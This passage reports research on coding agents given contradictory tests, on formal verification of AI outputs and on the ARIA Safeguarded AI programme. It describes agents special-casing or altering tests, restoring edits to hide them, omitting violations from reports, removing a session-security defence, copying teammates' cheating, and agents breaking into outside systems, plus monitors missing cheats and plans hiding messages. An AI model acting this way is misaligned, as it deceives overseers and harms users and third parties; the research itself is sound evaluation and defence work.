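Changing a wrong test leaves both the code and the test right, but an agent allowed to do this can also "correct" a right test that its code fails. Special-casing does the most direct damage, because it makes the function wrong while the tests pass.

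The benchmark therefore measures how an agent resolves the conflict between the tests and the specification. Reporting the conflict is a refusal, in the sense used for the battery, while special-casing the tests relaxes what was supposed to be a hard constraint.

### Building the benchmark

Zhong and colleagues started from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects with many files. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write two versions of each task. The *one-off* version changes the expected result of a single test, as in the example. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so passing both would require returning 4 and 5 for the same input. Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks.

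A badly made change to the tests could leave a task solvable. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the changed tests on the project's original fix and on the unfixed code, and removed any task where either version of the code passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

Even the SWE-bench check doesn't prove that every pass is a violation, because a bug report may leave some behaviour open, and a changed test of that behaviour wouldn't contradict the report. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) ran into this problem in *SpecGuard* when they made their own tasks in the same style. The conflicting version is more reliable, since an agent can't make a function return both 4 and 5 for the same input without cheating.

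### What the 2025 models did

Newer models have since replaced the eight that Zhong and colleagues tested, so the pass rates are historical. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Sonnet 3.7.

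The violations fell into four categories: altering the tests, special-casing the tested input, making comparisons succeed regardless of the value, and making a function keep track of earlier calls so that it could return different results for the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, each category accounted for more than 14% of violations for OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and o3. For the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, altering the tests accounted for more than 79%, although the prompt forbade it in capital letters.

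The rate counts only passes, so it leaves out agents that tried to get round a test and failed. A weak model can therefore score well because it lacks the skill to find a workaround. Agents broke the rule more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because a workaround takes some understanding of the code.

Zhong and colleagues also used the known violations to test monitors, language models that read an agent's record and look for cheating. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case that a monitor missed, the task was to stop relying on outdated settings. The agent instead made the software prefer them, as the wrong test required, and explained this as backward compatibility.

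### Instructions, locked tests and permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. In the loosest, they also told the agent to pass every test. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain why if a test contradicted the description. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the rate at which GPT-5 broke the rule fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks. The strict prompt helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 still broke the rule in 54% of conflicting tasks, compared with 66% with a looser prompt.

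Making test files read-only prevents an agent from editing them, while an instruction only makes edits less likely. Read-only tests worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by altering them, but agents could still special-case the tests. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

Locking a test, like freezing a specification in Philipp's verification farm, stops the agent from changing it. But if the test contradicts the specification, it will keep rejecting correct code until somebody notices the conflict.

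In another experiment, agents could flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The strict prompt had already told agents to stop, but in the standard set-up each failed submission led to feedback and another turn. Flagging gave agents a way to end the run, which also removed their later chances to break the rule. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly.

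Allowing several submissions seems to have made violations more common. Averaged over all models, it raised the violation rate from 33% to 38% on SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradict the specification, and the pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary ones.

### Rates for 2026 models

Several groups have since given impossible tasks to newer models. In *Truthgate*, a single-author preprint, Ghosh (2026) tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham's preprint gives a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on altered SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic uses its own impossible coding problems, and the table takes its results on these from second-hand accounts in AllThings.How and *Reward Hacking*.

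| Model | Tasks | Violation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One-off LiveCodeBench | 43% | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One-off LiveCodeBench | 5.6% | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | One-off LiveCodeBench | 3.3% | Ghosh |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Altered SWE-bench | 81% | Biyani and Dvijotham |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's problems | 45%, or 12.5% with a prompt against cheating | AllThings.How |
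| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's problems | 37.5%, or 20% with a prompt against cheating | *Reward Hacking* |

The table shows that the problem persists, but the tasks and prompts differ too much for it to rank the models across groups or show a trend since 2025.

None of Ghosh's three models passed any task whose tests contradicted each other. All their violations were special cases, which can satisfy one wrong test but not two contradictory ones. Sonnet's combined rate of 21.7% is therefore an average of 43% on tasks with a wrong test and zero on tasks with contradictory tests. Sixteen of the 55 violations across the models were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test, so repeated failure can't explain those sixteen.

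Ghosh also tested the effect of adding single sentences to Sonnet's prompt. On the same 60 one-off tasks, mentioning an AI reviewer reduced violations from 22 to 8, while mentioning a human reviewer or adding "This session is recorded" reduced them to 6. A plain request not to special-case tests reduced them to 1. Honest passes on 30 ordinary tasks hardly changed. These are large effects for one sentence, but they don't guarantee compliance.

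When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents named the special case in all 55 violations. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of 52 violations before he asked. In security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Ghosh's result may not extend to longer work, because his question invited disclosure and a special case in a short function is hard to miss.

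In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed the test that contradicted the specification, ran it and then restored it, so the final files contained no trace of the edits. Ghosh knew about them only because a program outside the agent's reach had logged every action.

Some violations could do real damage. In one of Biyani and Dvijotham's examples, the task told the agent to keep a defence against attackers taking over a user's session. The altered test failed with the defence in place, so the agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

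### Agents that see each other's work

Companies increasingly run coding agents in teams, where a rate of rule-breaking measured on a single agent may not apply. Vaid (2026), in the preprint *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade special treatment of the tests. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule in 7% of cases. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents broke it. In teams that were not told this and had no earlier work to read, 4 of 68 did.

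Agents on a team could read each other's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's violation pass the tests, 94% then broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer as a verifier, and it approved only one of 172 violations. But a rejected submission can still show other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of 172 agents broke the rule after seeing a violation in the shared record, nearly always one labelled as rejected.

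Agents broke the rule less often when other agents reported the conflict. In one experiment with a single offender, 61 of 80 agents copied it when nobody objected, 12 after one honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. The warning had to come early, because if the record already contained an accepted violation, 82% of agents still broke the rule after reading the warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

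### Finding the conflict first

Biyani and Dvijotham's system, SpecGuard, checks whether the tests contradict the specification before a coding agent starts work. One AI agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third writes the code that connects the two, and Lean's kernel checks whether the specification and tests conflict. For a function that should double its input, the specification gives 4 for input 2. If the test requires 5, the kernel can certify that any function meeting the specification must fail the test.

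With GPT-5.6 Sol doing the translation, SpecGuard certified 51.1% of the planted conflicts. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of cases, while a panel of five language-model judgments did so in 39.8%. Much of the difference arises because SpecGuard can return no verdict, as it did in 34.9% of cases. It also raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with 2.3% for the panel.

A certificate proves only that the two Lean texts disagree, and either text may misstate its source, as some of the Lean benchmark problems did. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 certificates were faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from public software projects. SpecGuard detected nine and certified eight.

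### How violations change a capability score

When a coding agent breaks the rules to pass a solvable task, the evaluator has to decide how to treat that pass. In June 2026, this decision changed one estimate by a factor of more than 20.

The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

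Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves two honestly, passes five by breaking the rules and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if violations count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is 40%, because two of the remaining five attempts are successes. Only the second method puts the model above 50%, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator treats violations.

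METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

| Treatment of violations | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
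| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Counting violations as failures may understate what the model could have done within the rules, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend, and judged that the model's software skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

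### What a low rate can establish

An agent may recognise a planted contradiction as a test and behave better than it would in real use. In only one of Ghosh's 570 transcripts without a monitoring notice did the agent say it suspected a test, but the transcripts did not include private reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the other agents suspected nothing. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that said they suspected a test cheated no less than the others.

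Phan and colleagues also object that an obvious contradiction may lead an agent to treat the task as broken and repair it openly, which is not dishonest. This happened in Ghosh's pilot study with a small model. When the prompt didn't forbid editing the tests, the model changed the contradictory one in nine of 12 runs and said so every time. CheatBench therefore uses tasks that appear possible and gives the agent access to a shortcut, such as a colleague's answer.

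An agent's rate of taking shortcuts on one kind of task poorly predicted its rate on another. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of nine agents, 11%, and took no shortcuts in software engineering. On mathematical research, where the shortcut was a file containing a claimed proof, it took the shortcut in 62% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's rate was also 0% in software engineering but 100% on tedious calculations, so testing either model only on software would have missed these violations.

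A high violation rate on impossible tasks can overstate how often agents break the rules on real ones, because most real tasks can be solved honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had four unearned passes in 48 attempts on one ordinary benchmark and none in 78 on another. Those rates are far below its 81% on altered SWE-bench tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measure violations on solvable tasks by comparing results on visible tests with results on hidden tests that combine the same features. Every leading agent they tried scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but gaps remained between visible and hidden results, and smaller models had larger gaps.

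METR warns that if future models show far fewer violations, an outside evaluator would struggle to tell whether they had become more honest or merely better at avoiding detection.

An agent pursuing a score can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face, and reward gaming was a contributing factor. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible security task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off an alarm. The task's rules did not prevent the attempt, and AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

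## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Neither tests nor instructions reliably kept these coding agents within their rules. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a stricter arrangement for powerful AI systems, in which an output takes effect only after a verifier has given a mathematical guarantee about its consequences. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

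They argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Even a million miles of safe autonomous driving would be weak evidence of future safety if conditions changed, for example if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The *world model* is a mathematical description of what each of the AI system's outputs could cause, and the *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must show that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. It may prove that a violation is impossible or prove an upper limit on its probability. A weaker option is to estimate that limit using a method that improves with more computing time.

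In this proposal, the world model is part of the trusted base, because whether selling power leaves a hospital short of electricity depends on facts about the world. A checker for SAT proofs needs no world model, because logic alone determines whether a set of clauses is contradictory.

The model also has to represent uncertainty. It can give a probability for rain tomorrow, but the probability that a particular person will act in a certain way may be unknown. In such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them.

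They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels from each scale.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
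| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and a proof of safety sets this bound at zero. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people can read the short checking program instead of the proof. However, errors in Lean's kernel show that even a small checker can be wrong.

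A high grade for one part doesn't make up for a low grade in another. A level 9 verifier could be used with a level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. The verifier's proofs would be correct about the simulator, but might not be true of the world.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Suppose an AI system proposes a control policy for the hospital's battery, which is a rule that chooses an action in every situation. At the start of each hour, the policy sells 1 kWh if the meter reads at least 3.2 kWh. Otherwise it recharges the battery. The specification requires the battery to hold at least 2 kWh at every moment until the grid fails and the hospital needs the reserve.

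In the world model, the meter is never wrong by more than 0.1 kWh, the battery leaks at most 0.1 kWh an hour, and recharging always outpaces the leak. When the policy sells, the battery therefore holds at least 3.1 kWh. The sale and the leak remove at most 1.1 kWh, leaving at least 2 kWh. When the policy recharges, the charge doesn't fall. If the model is right, a battery that starts with at least 2 kWh therefore never drops below that level.

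Cold weather might increase the leak beyond what the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* per step, a policy proved safe in the model will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If engineers set *ε* to 1 in 10,000 per hour, the probability of a violation is at most 0.24% over a day and 58% over a year.

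| Input or result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2 kWh is enough for the hospital | People decide |
| Limits on meter error, leakage and recharging | Assumed in the world model |
| The policy keeps 2 kWh whenever the model is right | Proved |
| The model fails in at most 1 hour in 10,000 | Estimated |
| At most a 0.24% chance of a violation in a day | Calculated from the proof and the estimate |

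The final figure is only as reliable as the estimate of *ε*, which must hold for the policy that the optimiser proposes. Engineers who measured leakage in ordinary use may be too optimistic if that policy works the battery much harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and checking it again before renewal. If each approval lasted a day, the risk would be at most 0.24% per approval, but the limit over a year would still be 58%. Renewal reduces the risk only if someone uses it to recalibrate the meter or correct the model.

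### A proof with every program

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that the AI system supply the proof. They build on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. For the battery, the AI system would have to submit the argument above along with its policy. The checker can be small. They cite one for the formal language MetaMath that takes only 300 lines of Python.

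Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs with safety proofs won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, write ordinary programs and search for proofs. This would make verification easier but might make the programs less capable. The two acknowledge that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, so their plan depends on AI converting what a network has learned into an ordinary program.

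Tegmark and Omohundro also want chips that run a program only if it comes with a valid proof, and similar locks on drones and DNA synthesisers. They write that such hardware would make it "provably physically impossible" for a system to break its specification. This overstates what a proof can do, because a proof about a chip covers only the kinds of interference that its model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

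### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson makes a broader version of this objection in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, he argues that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance spacecraft's landing on Mars, where the guarantee covered bugs in the onboard software but not the landing itself or a defective transistor.

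The proposal's defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can still support a proof that a part won't overheat. The model needs to include everything that could really happen. But a very cautious model makes the verifier reject useful plans, as with the vehicle that had to stay parked because its brakes might fail.

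The post cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that simplified models can work. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and it can beat most people. However, the post acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error limit, so the robot's success shows that the model was useful but doesn't show that it was sound.

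Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. However, a guarantee that people could trust would require a model that accounts for rare events and that humans can inspect, and the AI system could carry out its plans without one.

The proposal also includes a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands over to a backup if the two disagree. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is, so it is useful even with a guarantee. One critic, commenting on the post, thought monitoring an excellent idea but said it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The monitor helps only if it detects the problem while the backup can still prevent harm.

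### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define formally. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler measure might match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once an optimiser pursues the measure.

The proposal's appendix offers a starting point for defining harm. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and another action would have led to a better one. For example, if the battery sells 3 kWh just before a power cut and leaves the hospital with 1 kWh, the sale caused harm if the default is a 2 kWh reserve, but not if the default is having no battery. Whoever writes the specification still has to choose the default, and that choice can determine whether an action counts as harmful.

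The proposal's defenders don't claim to know how to specify safety formally for every use of AI. They think chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended. For narrower uses, they would list the states that a system must avoid. They also suggest proving only that a trusted backup can still recover the system, as in the Simplex architecture, because this is often easier to specify than safety in general.

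DNA synthesis shows how much the choice of rule matters. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking whether a virus could enter human cells, while acknowledging that this would also block some helpful gene therapies. That rule covers only infection, but Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a specification for DNA synthesis that also covers toxic chemicals. In a comment on the post, Omohundro describes a simpler rule that lets the synthesis machine make only sequences on an approved list. A small verifier could enforce this, but a safety board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless.

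### Whether proofs about large systems are feasible

In a talk quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the weights of AI models are "completely intractable to reason about". The proposal's defenders largely agree, but say they don't need proofs about large models. The verifier checks the plan or program the model produces, just as the power-scheduling method checks drafts without assuming anything about the language model that wrote them.

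An AI system might still hide a message or a harmful side effect in a plan that passes the check. The post therefore suggests also proving that the plan is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then only supply that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few practical tasks have just one valid answer. Many policies would keep the battery's reserve intact, so someone would have to add conditions until only one policy met them all, then prove that no other did. As one commenter pointed out, the time the system takes to answer could also carry information.

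Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took people enormous effort, whereas AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs, but argues that many of the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification. The proposal's defenders expect AI assistants to help with these too, by suggesting changes and finding counterexamples for people to review. There is less reason for confidence about this, because checking a proof does not show whether the model matches the world.

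### Agarwal's impossibility argument

An *aligned* AI system is one that behaves as people intend. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint revised in May 2026, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and fast at once, but that any two of these properties are possible together. Fast here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

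The first part of the argument is about computation. Deciding whether a neural network satisfies a property for every input belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe no algorithm can always solve quickly. For systems that can run any program, the task is impossible in general, because Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about what every program computes. Agarwal notes that today's language models have limited memory and precision, so only the result about speed applies to them.

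The second part concerns evidence. Suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. It counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tests no input in that interval can't tell the systems apart, so to remain sound it must reject both, including the aligned one. With *n* tests, the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems can lie where the verifier wrongly rejects a range of thresholds at least

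1 ÷ (2(*n* + 1))

wide. For nine tests, this is 0.05.

This second part works only if the verifier can learn about the system solely by testing inputs. A verifier that can read the system's parameters could simply compare the threshold with 0.05. Agarwal's own experiment uses such a verifier. It calculates the range of values that each layer of a small network could produce, which covers infinitely many inputs in one pass. It certified at most 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe. The calculated ranges may have been too wide to certify the rest, or the network may really have broken the rule in places, since its accuracy on a grid of test points was only 95%.

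The result about computation is better supported, but it concerns verifiers that must give the right answer for every system. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require such a verifier. Its verifier can reject any system that comes without a checkable proof. It then gives up completeness but stays sound and fast. Agarwal accepts that sound, fast certification is possible for a bounded set of inputs.

The argument is even weaker against checking a single output. A verifier can add up a day's purchases and sales to check whether a battery schedule keeps 2 kWh in reserve, regardless of what the AI system that wrote it might do on other inputs. Approving a restricted controller is harder, because the proof must cover every state the controller could encounter. Designers can keep the proof manageable by choosing a simple controller and a limited setting, as with the proven regions for aircraft advisories.

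Agarwal's practical warning does apply to restricted controllers. Ensuring that the verified set includes the inputs that will occur in use may be harder than the verification itself. For a single plan, the equivalent difficulty is ensuring that the world model covers what could happen when someone carries out the plan.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, co-wrote the 2024 paper. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier, or *gatekeeper*.

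In November 2025 the programme cancelled a funding round for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and would probably soon acquire many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. The £18 million set aside for the round went to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

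The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. ARIA said events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability weakens the case for a gatekeeper as protection against AI in general, since anyone with access to a powerful model can run it without one. In a May 2026 plan, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

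The results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically and identified promising uses. ARIA's account of the project doesn't report a safety guarantee for a working system, and Ammann's plan sets out goals rather than measured guarantees. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

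The evidence from bounded domains is stronger. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These tests support the claim that verification can secure software with a clear specification, but they didn't involve a powerful AI system or a general definition of harm.

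The critic who welcomed monitoring but doubted the guarantee also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the proposal is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. The critic called the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter thought it unfair to call it that less than a year after the paper appeared, and pointed to the projects that ARIA and others were funding as tests of the idea.

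Since the change of direction, ARIA's projects have been better suited to testing whether AI can lower the cost of verified software than to testing whether anyone can limit the harm from a general-purpose AI system. Verifying a container could prove that an agent can't reach certain files or networks, but not that everything the agent does through permitted channels is harmless.
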